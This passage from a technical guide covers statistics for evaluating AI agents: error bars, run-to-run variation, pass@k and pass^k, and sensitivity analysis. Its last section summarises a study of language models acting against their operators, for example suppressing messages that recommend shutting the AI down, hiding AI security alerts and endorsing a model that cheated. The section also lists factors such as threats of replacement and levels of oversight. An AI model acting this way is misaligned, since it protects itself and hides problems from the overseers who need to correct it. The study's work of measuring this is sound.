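Replacing a tenth of the logs with runs of the new agent more than doubles the value of the data. Targeted trials are even better because they spend less time on routine requests that the logs already cover. A tester who ignored the limits of the environment would expect the result in the last row of the table but not get it.

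Li, Bi and Ding tested their method in a grid maze, in a simulated spacecraft landing and on driving logs from Waymo. They report more accurate estimates than with logs alone or with other ways of choosing trials. They cite language-model agents as a reason for the work, but did not test any. To apply the method to the refund agent, a tester would need a short list of states that captures what matters in a conversation, and a way to make a trial policy steer real or simulated customers into disputes. If the shop already has a simulated environment and can run the new agent cheaply, plain live runs need neither.

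## Run-to-run variation and error bars

An agent that succeeds in 60% of its test runs would probably get a different score if the tester repeated the test. The agent and the simulated customer may act differently in the same scenario, and any new scenarios the tester draws might be easier or harder than the old ones. Whether an error bar should cover both kinds of variation depends on what the tester wants to claim.

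### Variation within and between scenarios

Suppose the shop draws $M$ scenarios and runs the agent $N$ times on each. Let $\theta_i$ be the agent's true success rate on scenario $i$, the share of runs that would succeed if the runs continued forever. The success rate observed over $N$ runs varies around $\theta_i$ by chance, with variance $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)/N$, just as the share of heads varies over $N$ tosses of a biased coin.

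The true rates also differ from one scenario to the next. Let $V_b$ be their variance between scenarios, and let $V_w$ be the average of $\theta_i(1-\theta_i)$, the variance within scenarios. The observed rate on a randomly drawn scenario then has variance $V_b + V_w/N$. The overall success rate $\hat\mu$ is the mean of $M$ independent rates of this kind, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{V_b + V_w/N}{M}.$$

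Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for agents. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance the same way for questions put to a language model.

For example, an evaluation might have $M = 100$ scenarios, a mean success rate $\mu$ of 0.6 and $V_b = 0.09$. Since the average of $\theta_i^2$ is $\mu^2 + V_b$, the variance within scenarios is $V_w = 0.6 - 0.36 - 0.09 = 0.15$. With one run per scenario, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.09+0.15)/100}$, or 4.9 percentage points. The second column of the table shows how this error changes with more runs.

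| Runs per scenario | Error for the population of scenarios | Error for these 100 scenarios only | Error if each run counts as a new scenario (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

More runs reduce $V_w/N$ but do not change $V_b$, so the error in the second column never falls below 3.0 points. Treating 1,000 runs on 100 scenarios as 1,000 separate scenarios gives a standard error of 1.5 points, less than half the correct value of 3.2. Milletarì and Kundu show the same mistake in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where the correct standard error was 7.3 points and the naive one was 2.5.

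A tester can calculate the correct standard error without knowing $V_b$ or $V_w$. Both already contribute to the variation in observed success rates across scenarios, so the tester computes the sample variance of those rates, divides it by $M$ and takes the square root. Separating $V_b$ from $V_w$ requires at least two runs of each scenario.

If scenarios cost nothing to write, the best use of 1,000 runs is to run 1,000 scenarios once each, which brings the error down to 1.5 points. But a new scenario may need a database, a customer and a checked answer, while another run of an old scenario needs only computing time. If a scenario costs $c_s$ to write and a run costs $c_r$, the smallest error for a given budget comes from about

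$$N = \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{V_b}\cdot\frac{c_s}{c_r}}$$

runs per scenario. In the example, if writing a scenario costs as much as 20 runs, this gives about six.

### This test set or the wider population

The second column of the table applies to a shop that wants to know how the agent will handle next month's requests, because those requests will differ from the test scenarios. The third column applies to a developer who wants to know whether an update has reduced the agent's success rate on the company's fixed set of 100 scenarios. Because the scenarios are fixed, $V_b$ drops out and the variance is $V_w/(NM)$.

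In an intermediate case, the shop has written 200 scenarios, draws 100 at random, and makes a claim only about the 200. Half of them are in the test, so the shop can multiply $V_b$ by $1 - 100/200$. With ten runs per scenario, the error is then 2.4 points. Qiu (2026) found in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that predictions of how much a score would vary were off by 13 to 35% when they omitted corrections of this kind.

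### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured run-to-run variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by testing three language models on SWE-bench Verified. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks asks an agent to fix a reported problem in a public software project, and automated tests check the fix. They combined each model with two programs for running it and two settings for randomness, which made 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted every task ten times, producing 60,000 episodes in total.

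A developer who ran the benchmark once would have gotten one of ten scores for each configuration. Across configurations, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Unlike the gap between highest and lowest, the standard deviation does not tend to grow with more runs.

Every repetition used the same 500 tasks, so these numbers reflect only the variation within tasks. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview, run with the R2E-Gym program, had a mean score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which implies that $V_w$ and $V_b$ were both about 0.11. Averaging ten runs would reduce the error for these 500 tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5. If the tasks were independent draws from a wider population, the error for that population would fall only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

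Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many repetitions of the whole benchmark a developer needs to detect an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

repetitions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between repetitions. With $\sigma = 1.5$ points, a two-point improvement takes 9 repetitions per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers are for a claim about the same 500 tasks. Showing that one agent is also better on other tasks of this kind requires allowing for how the difference between the agents varies from task to task.

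#### Temperature and early divergence

Developers sometimes try to remove this variation by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most probable token. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0, and the variation was never smaller than at the model's recommended temperature. Lowering the temperature also reduced DeepSWE-preview's score with one of the two programs, from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0.

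Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise and explains why this may not work even in theory. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, it always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance within questions, $V_w$, falls to zero, but the variance between questions, $V_b$, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run per question is then as noisy as before, and repeating the questions no longer reduces the noise.

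Runs of the same task usually began to differ almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Two runs by another model were identical for the first 93 tokens. The model then planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the project's source in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

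Bjarnason and colleagues expect outcomes to vary more in longer episodes because small differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Two runs can also reach the same result by different routes, so an early difference in wording does not by itself make the outcome less predictable.

#### Flaws in the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended instead, may not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are also broken.

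These flaws make the scores unreliable measures of coding skill, and they could also have changed the amount of variation. A test that rejects every correct fix produces ten failures in ten runs, which adds to the differences between tasks but not to the variation within a task. A test that accepts only some correct fixes can add variation within a task, because the result depends on which fix the agent writes. The main finding still holds, because the same agents got different scores on the same tasks with the same tests.

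Current agents may not vary by the same amount. In the study, average scores ran from about 16% to 64%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97% as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark. At 97%, $V_w$ is at most 0.97 × 0.03, so the standard deviation over 500 tasks is at most 0.8 points. It could be much larger on harder tasks that current agents solve about half the time.

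### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* describes how the variation divides between scenarios and runs:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}.$$

The share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. In the refund example it is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. A value near 1 means that the agent nearly always succeeds on some scenarios and nearly always fails on the others, so a second run adds little information. At 0, the agent has the same success rate on every scenario, and a second run of an old scenario adds as much information as a run of a new one.

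*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured it on two sets of questions, with 64 runs per question for most models. On GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, the values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models and difficulty levels. On a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. A language model judged the answers, so any inconsistency in its judgments is part of the measured variation.

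Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises, because they interpret a higher correlation as greater consistency. Their results for the 26 hardest GAIA questions show a problem with this interpretation. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Model with web search | Success rate | ICC | $V_b$ | $V_w$ |
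|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 0.160 | 0.09 |

GPT-5's intraclass correlation is twice GPT-4o's, but its results on a given question varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's results varied little because it failed nearly every time. GPT-5's correlation is higher because it did well on some questions and badly on others, so the variance between questions, $V_b$, increased by a larger factor than the variance between runs on the same question, $V_w$. A tester who cares about consistency should report $V_w$ as well.

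The study also suggests that estimating the intraclass correlation on the hardest questions takes at least 32 runs per question. For GPT-4o, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.38 with four, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Most of this fall is probably bias, because Mustahsan and colleagues estimate $V_b$ by the variance of the observed success rates, which also contains $V_w/N$. If the true value were 0.296, this method would give about 0.48 with two runs, 0.40 with four and 0.35 with eight. Subtracting an estimate of $V_w/N$ removes the bias, but the result will still be noisy with only 26 questions.

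### Steps of one episode

Sometimes a tester wants a rate per step, such as the share of tool calls that follow the shop's rules. Steps in the same episode are not independent, because an agent that misreads the return policy early on may break the rules repeatedly. One hundred episodes of 20 steps therefore provide fewer than 2,000 independent observations.

Let each step's outcome have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two steps of the same episode have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean over an episode's $m$ steps is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$:

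$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)r\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*, and Qiu uses it to plan tests of language models. With 20 steps and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 steps then estimate a mean only as precisely as 2,000/6.7, or about 299, independent steps would.

Making episodes longer adds little information. One hundred episodes of 1,000 steps would be equivalent to 333 independent steps, and the total could not exceed 100/0.3 however long the episodes were. The same 2,000 steps, collected from 200 episodes of ten steps, would be equivalent to 541 independent steps. The same rule applies to repeated runs of one scenario, with the intraclass correlation in place of $r$. In the refund example, ten runs on each of 100 scenarios are equivalent to 229 runs on separate scenarios.

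Miller reports a similar effect for test questions that share a reading passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It increased the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

Neighbouring steps in a real episode usually resemble each other more than distant ones, so a single correlation is a simplification. The tester can avoid estimating correlations by computing one number per episode, such as the share of correct tool calls, and treating it as one observation. The figure of 299 also applies only to a mean. Comparing early and late steps in the same episodes can be more precise, because each episode's overall difficulty cancels out. This matters when measuring how the chance of failure changes from step to step.

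### At least one success or all successes

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. One may solve 60% of the scenarios every time and the rest never, while the other solves every scenario 60% of the time. They can be distinguished by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of a scenario succeeds, and *pass^k*, the probability that all $k$ succeed. Both equal the average success rate when $k$ is 1. For $k = 3$, both measures are 60% for the first agent. For the second, pass@3 is 94% and pass^3 is 22%.

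If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $N$ runs of a scenario, the unbiased estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The symbol $\binom{N}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $N$, so the estimate of pass^k is the share of these choices in which every run succeeded. With six successes in ten runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. All three succeeded in 20 of them, so the estimate of pass^3 is 17%. All three failed in 4, so at least one succeeded in the other 116, and the estimate of pass@3 is 97%.

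Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ is simpler but biased upward. If the true rate is 0.5, three runs all succeed 12.5% of the time, but the cube of the rate observed in ten runs averages 16.25%, because lucky results raise the cube more than unlucky ones lower it. Milletarì and Kundu add that this shortcut in effect draws runs with replacement, so it can count one successful run as several separate successes.

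The tester has to compute either measure for each scenario and then average the results. Applying the power to the overall success rate instead assumes that every scenario is equally hard. For two of the configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the table compares the measured results with those expected under that assumption.

| Agent | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
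| DeepSWE-preview, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| If all tasks were equally hard | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| If all tasks were equally hard | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |

Retrying helps much less than it would if attempts were independent, because the agent fails many tasks every time. For the same reason, solving a task once is good evidence that the agent can solve it again. The independence assumption is still appropriate for different tasks that arrive at random. DeepSWE-preview has about a 0.5% probability of solving five such tasks in a row, compared with 15.5% for solving one randomly chosen task on all five attempts.

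Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts do little harm and a reliable check can identify a successful one, such as when a coding agent writes five versions of a program and good automated tests are available to choose among them. Pass^k is better for the refund agent, because many customers will bring the same kind of problem and each needs a correct result the first time. Pass@k is the wrong measure there, since a correct fifth attempt does not undo four refunds to the wrong card. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench to measure this kind of consistency.

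Using both pass@k and pass^k can show what has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks from Thinkingbox. Average success rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the kind of business. The differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were too small to distinguish from chance, while the estimates of pass^k rose. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

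### Resampling whole scenarios

For a plain average, the standard error across scenarios is enough, and Miller considers resampling unnecessary unless the sampling or the estimate is complicated. It is useful for a measure such as errors per tool call, where both the number of errors and the number of calls vary between episodes. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $M$ scenarios from the test at random, with replacement, and keep all the runs of each scenario together.
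2. Compute the measure on this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps 10,000 times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

If the first step drew individual runs from the whole pool, the interval would be too narrow, for the same reason as in the last column of the first table. Also drawing new runs within each selected scenario would count much of the run-to-run variation twice, since each scenario's observed success rate already includes it. To compare two agents on the same scenarios, the tester keeps both agents' results for each scenario together when resampling. For a claim about a fixed test set, the tester keeps every scenario and resamples only the runs within each one, which requires several runs per scenario.

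Resampling cannot make up for a test with very few independent groups of tasks. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. Qiu checked this by resampling whole groups of related tasks, such as all the tasks from one software project. The intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 100 mathematics problems from ten groups, and 53% of the time with 40 coding tasks from two groups. With a single group they never did, because every new sample was identical to the original. Scenarios written from one template can also form such a group, so a test with many scenarios may still have few independent groups.

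### Small test sets

The usual 95% interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Intervals from ordinary resampling were also unreliable.

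The normal approximation fails most visibly near 0 and 100%. If an agent succeeds on all 20 scenarios of a test, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Resampling gives the same result because there are no failures to draw. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent runs, and with $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

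$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% |

The choice of interval hardly matters in the last row, where the success rate is moderate and there are 100 runs. Qiu's results also suggest that extreme success rates cause much of the normal interval's inaccuracy. With 40 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, normal intervals contained an agent's score on all 500 tasks 95% of the time, but Qiu excluded agents that scored below 10% or above 90%. Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large tests, so testers can use them without deciding whether a test is large enough for the normal approximation.

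The Wilson interval assumes independent results, so it suits a test with one run per scenario. Entering 200 runs on 20 scenarios as $n = 200$ would again treat repeated runs as new scenarios. For grouped results, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. It was the only method they tried that worked at every sample size, but their simulation favoured it because they generated the data from the same model they used to analyse it. When they changed the assumptions behind the data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

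## Measuring which scenario features change the outcome

Testers can use *sensitivity analysis* to find out which features of a scenario make an agent fail, which an overall success rate does not show. They vary the features and measure how much of the variation in outcomes is associated with each one.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose that in some refund scenarios the lookup tool times out on its first call (feature A), and in some the customer starts by giving a wrong order number (feature B). The agent has these invented success rates:

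| | Correct order number | Wrong order number first (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool works | 90% | 70% |
| Tool times out once (A) | 80% | 20% |

A tester who changes one feature at a time starts with neither problem, then adds each one separately. The time-out alone lowers the success rate from 90% to 80%, and the wrong number alone lowers it to 70%. When both occur, the rate is 20%, well below the 60% the tester might expect from adding the two effects. Perhaps, after a time-out, the agent treats the message "no such order" as another fault and keeps retrying the wrong number.

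This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. Changing one feature at a time cannot reveal it, because the tester never runs the agent with both problems at once. With ten features that can each be on or off, this method covers 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

A *factorial experiment* varies several features together. This uses runs more efficiently because every run gives information about every feature. Suppose a tester varies whether there is a time-out and whether the order number is wrong, with 100 runs in each of the four conditions. The tester can compare the 200 runs with a time-out to the 200 without one, and can use the same 400 runs to study the effect of the wrong order number.

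### Sobol indices

Let $Y$ be the outcome. The *first-order sensitivity index* of feature A is the share of the variance of $Y$ that remains after averaging over everything except A:

$$S_A = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The *total index* also includes every interaction that involves A. It is the share left over once all the other inputs, written $X_{-A}$, have explained as much as they can:

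$$S_A^{\text{tot}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{-A}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

These are called Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, and they assume that the inputs are independent.

In the example, let the four conditions be equally likely and let $Y$ be the success rate in a condition. The mean is 0.65. The average rate is 0.5 with a time-out and 0.8 without, so each is 0.15 from the mean, and A explains a variance of $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The average is 0.45 with a wrong number and 0.85 without, so B explains $0.20^2 = 0.04$. The total variance between the four conditions is

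$$\frac{0.25^2 + 0.05^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.45^2}{4} = 0.0725.$$

A alone therefore explains 31% of the variance and B alone 55%. The remaining 14% comes from their interaction. The total indices are 45% for A and 69% for B, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

### Which variance is being divided

The tester sees only whether each run passes or fails, not these success rates. With an overall success rate of 0.65, the variance of a single run's outcome is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Most of this is variation between runs of the same condition.

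| Source of variation | Share of variance between conditions | Share of variance between single runs |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 31% | 10% |
| B alone | 55% | 18% |
| Interaction of A and B | 14% | 4% |
| Run-to-run variation | Not included | 68% |

A's effect is the same in both columns, but its share falls from 31% to 10% because the second total includes the noise. If the tester averages ten runs per condition and divides the variance of those averages, A's share is 26%. So a claim that time-outs explain a quarter of the variance means little unless the analyst says which variance was divided.

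*Exploiting deterministic algorithms to perform global sensitivity analysis* (Kouye, Mazo and colleagues, 2023) handles partly random outcomes by treating the noise as a separate input. The paper applies this method to a simulated epidemic in a population of 2,005. The number of people with symptoms depended mostly on chance early in the epidemic, and later depended far more on the transmission rate than on anything else.

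They also prove that some of the resulting shares depend on how the program uses its random numbers. In their example, $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability and $Z$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. One program computes $XZ$ and the other $X^2Z$. For each value of $X$, both produce the same distribution of outcomes, so running them with a new $Z$ each time can't distinguish them. But if $Z$ stays fixed and $X$ changes, the first program's output changes sign and the second's stays the same. So the total index of $X$ is 100% in the first program and 0% in the second.

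A tester who fixes the random seed and changes one feature has the same problem. The change in outcome may depend on whether the program draws all its random numbers from one list or uses a separate list for each decision, as Klein and colleagues recommend. Kouye and colleagues show that this ambiguity does not affect the first-order index of a feature or the total index of the noise. It also does not affect the results when the tester divides only the variance between conditions, because the noise has already been averaged out.

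### Pick and freeze

Computing a first-order index directly requires the average outcome for each value of a feature. This is easy when a feature has two values, but harder when it is a price or a whole series of events. The *pick-and-freeze* method estimates the index from pairs of runs:

1. Draw a scenario, run the agent and record the outcome $Y$.
2. Keep ("freeze") feature A. Draw ("pick") new values for all the other features, use fresh randomness, run the agent again and record the outcome $Y^A$.
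3. Repeat this for $N$ pairs, compute the covariance of $Y$ and $Y^A$, and divide it by the variance of $Y$.

The two runs in a pair share only feature A. For a given value of A, their outcomes are independent and have the same expected value, so any covariance across pairs must come from the way this expected value changes with A. Hence

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Y^A) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A]\big).$$

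In the example, two runs with the same value of A both succeed with probability ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.8² = 0.445. Two unrelated runs both succeed with probability 0.65² = 0.4225. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance that A explains. If the tester freezes A and B and changes only the noise, both runs succeed with probability 0.495. The difference from 0.4225 is then 0.0725, which is the variance between conditions. To get a total index for A, the tester freezes everything except A and subtracts the resulting index from 1.

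The method treats the agent as a black box, but it needs many runs. The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, with a constant that can be large (Grandjacques, Janon and colleagues, 2014, *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices*). With 1,000 pairs in the refund example, A's 31% share has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, even if the tester already knows the total variance between conditions. Dividing the same 2,000 runs equally among the four conditions and calculating the share from their success rates reduces the standard error to about 3 points. Pick and freeze is more useful when there are too many possible values to run each one repeatedly.

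### Inputs and outcomes that change over time

An agent that buys electricity for a town faces a series of 24 hourly loads, and treating each hour as a separate feature can count the same variation in cost many times. Suppose the day's cost is proportional to the total load. If loads follow a normal distribution and have the correlations used earlier, 0.8 between neighbouring hours and falling geometrically with distance, the load at noon alone explains 40% of the variance in cost. The shares for all 24 hours add up to 750%. They overlap because a high load at noon usually comes with high loads at eleven and one.

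Treating the whole series as a single input removes this double counting. The series then has a share of 100%, as it should when nothing else affects the cost. In a pick-and-freeze test, the tester holds the entire day of loads fixed, whether recorded or made by block resampling, and redraws everything else.

Grandjacques and colleagues define such an index for an outcome $Y_t$ measured at time $t$. If $X_0, \ldots, X_t$ are the values of one input series up to that time, the index is

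$$S_t^X = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_t \mid X_0, \ldots, X_t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y_t)}.$$

This index measures dependence on the entire past of the series, whereas an index based on $X_t$ alone would miss delayed effects. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome retains one fifth of its previous value at each step, and the index settles after about three steps because older inputs hardly matter. An agent may have a much longer memory. If an outage at step 2 makes it write down a wrong conclusion, that conclusion can still affect its actions at step 30.

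When the outcome is also a series, such as whether the agent makes an error at each step, the tester could calculate an index for every step. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017) show in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes* why these indices are hard to interpret. They simulated a swinging mechanical system with an uncertain starting position, frequency and damping (the rate at which the movement dies away). The index for damping rose over time while the total variance shrank towards zero, so damping explained a growing share of a variance that was becoming very small.

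Their remedy is to add up the explained variance and the total variance over time before dividing. If $D^X(t)$ is the variance that input $X$ explains at time $t$ and $D(t)$ is the total, the aggregated index is

$$\frac{\int_0^T D^X(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T D(t)\,dt}.$$

Suppose an agent's variance between scenarios is 0.002 at step 2, where tool faults explain 90% of it, and 0.1 at step 10, where they explain 10%. The plain average of the two shares is 50%, but the aggregated share is (0.0018 + 0.01)/0.102, or about 12%, because nearly all the variation occurs at step 10. The same aggregation works for the total index.

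Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model*, apply a similar idea to a model of blood sugar, using data from 192 people with type 1 diabetes. They multiply the index at each moment by the variance at that moment, divided by the highest variance in a time window, and then average over the window. An input that explains all the variance can still score well below 100% if the variance is concentrated in a few moments, so the scores can rank inputs within a window but are not shares of its variance. They also found that the importance of each parameter changed with the meals and insulin doses. An agent's sensitivity to tool faults could likewise differ between quiet and busy days, so the tester should calculate it under several kinds of event series.

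### Correlated features and Shapley effects

Features are often correlated in real use. On busy days, for example, the lookup tool times out more often and hurried customers are more likely to mistype an order number. Suppose the success rates in the refund example stay the same, but neither problem occurs in 40% of scenarios, both occur in 40%, and each occurs alone in 10%. Many failures partly caused by wrong order numbers would then be attributed to the time-out, and vice versa.

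| Share of variance between conditions | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| A, first-order | 31% | 69% |
| B, first-order | 55% | 80% |
| A, total | 45% | 20% |
| B, total | 69% | 31% |
| A, Shapley effect | 38% | 45% |
| B, Shapley effect | 62% | 55% |

With correlated features, the first-order indices add up to about 150%, so subtracting them from 100% gives a meaningless interaction share of about −50%. Each total index is also smaller than the corresponding first-order index, although it is supposed to include the first-order effect plus interactions. Grandjacques and colleagues note that with dependent inputs, an index still lies between 0 and 1, but the usual interaction term is not defined and the shares need not add up to 1.

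Their example is the temperature in a classroom. The temperature of the corridor outside had little random variation of its own but received a substantial share, which they attribute partly to its covariance with the other temperatures. To keep using pick and freeze, they split the other inputs into a part predicted from the frozen series and an independent remainder, and redraw only the remainder. This requires all the inputs to follow normal distributions, so it doesn't work for text messages or for faults that are either present or absent. If a scenario program draws the time-out first and then draws the order number with a probability that depends on the time-out, the tester can simply freeze the time-out and rerun only the second draw.

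That gives a correct estimate of the first-order index, but doesn't settle how to divide the overlap. *Shapley effects*, which apply an idea from game theory for dividing the gains of cooperation, do so by a fixed rule. Add the features one at a time in every possible order, record how much explained variance each feature adds, and average over the orders. If $V_A$ is the variance explained by A alone and $V_{AB}$ the variance explained by both, A's effect is

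$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,V_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V_{AB} - V_B\big).$$

The first term is what A adds when it comes first, and the second is what it adds after B. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to the total variance. When the features are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

This rule can assign a share of the variance to a feature that has no influence on the agent. For example, a harmless notice that appears mainly on busy days will receive a share because it predicts time-outs. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features, since twelve features have 4,096 subsets. No method of dividing variance shows how much a repair would improve the success rate, but the shop can calculate this directly from the four success rates. If the time-outs stopped and nothing else changed, the success rate in the correlated example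 would rise from 59% to 80%.

### Twelve factors in simulated workplaces

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the largest experiment of this kind on language models. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) investigated what makes models act against the wishes of the people they work for. They call this *unsanctioned behaviour* because it may have causes other than bad intentions, such as confusion. They tested 23 models in 11 environments based on six scenarios, for a total of 628,653 runs.

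| Scenario | Environments | Example of unsanctioned behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company email assistant | 3 | Leaks information about a spying operation after a fabricated official request | 23% |
| Personal assistant | 1 | Does not send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips | 10% |
| Message sorter for a chief executive | 3 | Suppresses a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI | 5% |
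| Spam filter | 1 | Marks an AI-related security alert as spam | 6% |
| Security analyst | 2 | Does not escalate an incident in which an AI may have copied itself out | 29% |
| Reviewer of test records | 1 | Recommends deployment although a copy of the model cheated | 51% |

These percentages depend on how often the researchers ran each model, so they are not estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in use. A second language model judged each run against a specific description of the behaviour.

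The researchers varied twelve factors independently of each other. They call the first six *strategic*, because a system that pursues a goal would have reason to respond to them.

| Factor | What the researchers varied | Frequency in the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | The standing instructions give the model a goal | 89% |
| Goal conflict | The goal clashes with what people at the company want | 75% |
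| Threat | An AI faces replacement or another threat | Replacement 50%, other 25% |
| Oversight | Someone will review the model's actions | 25% |
| Efficacy | The unsanctioned action would work | 85% |
| Privacy of reasoning | Whether people can read the model's reasoning | 8 versions |
| Instruction against misalignment | A warning, nothing, or encouragement to be creative | Warning 15% |
| Independence | Encouragement to act alone or to consult people | Act alone 70% |
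| Reasoning instruction | How to think about the task | 6 versions |
| Filler | A large amount of irrelevant material | 80% |
| Date | When the scenario takes place | 8 dates, equally often |
| Reasoning label | The name of the tag that marks the reasoning | 8 names, equally often |

Only four of the 11 environments varied all twelve factors, and the other seven left out between one and three. Running all combinations once would take about 7.4 million runs, so the researchers drew combinations at random. They then fitted a *logistic regression*, which gives the probability of unsanctioned behaviour as

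$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \cdots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}.$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for each model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$'s value. The researchers used a Bayesian version, which starts from a broad range of possible effects and narrows it as data come in. The effects add on a logarithmic scale, so each one multiplies the *odds* (the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence). Doubling the odds raises a probability from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

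#### What changed behaviour

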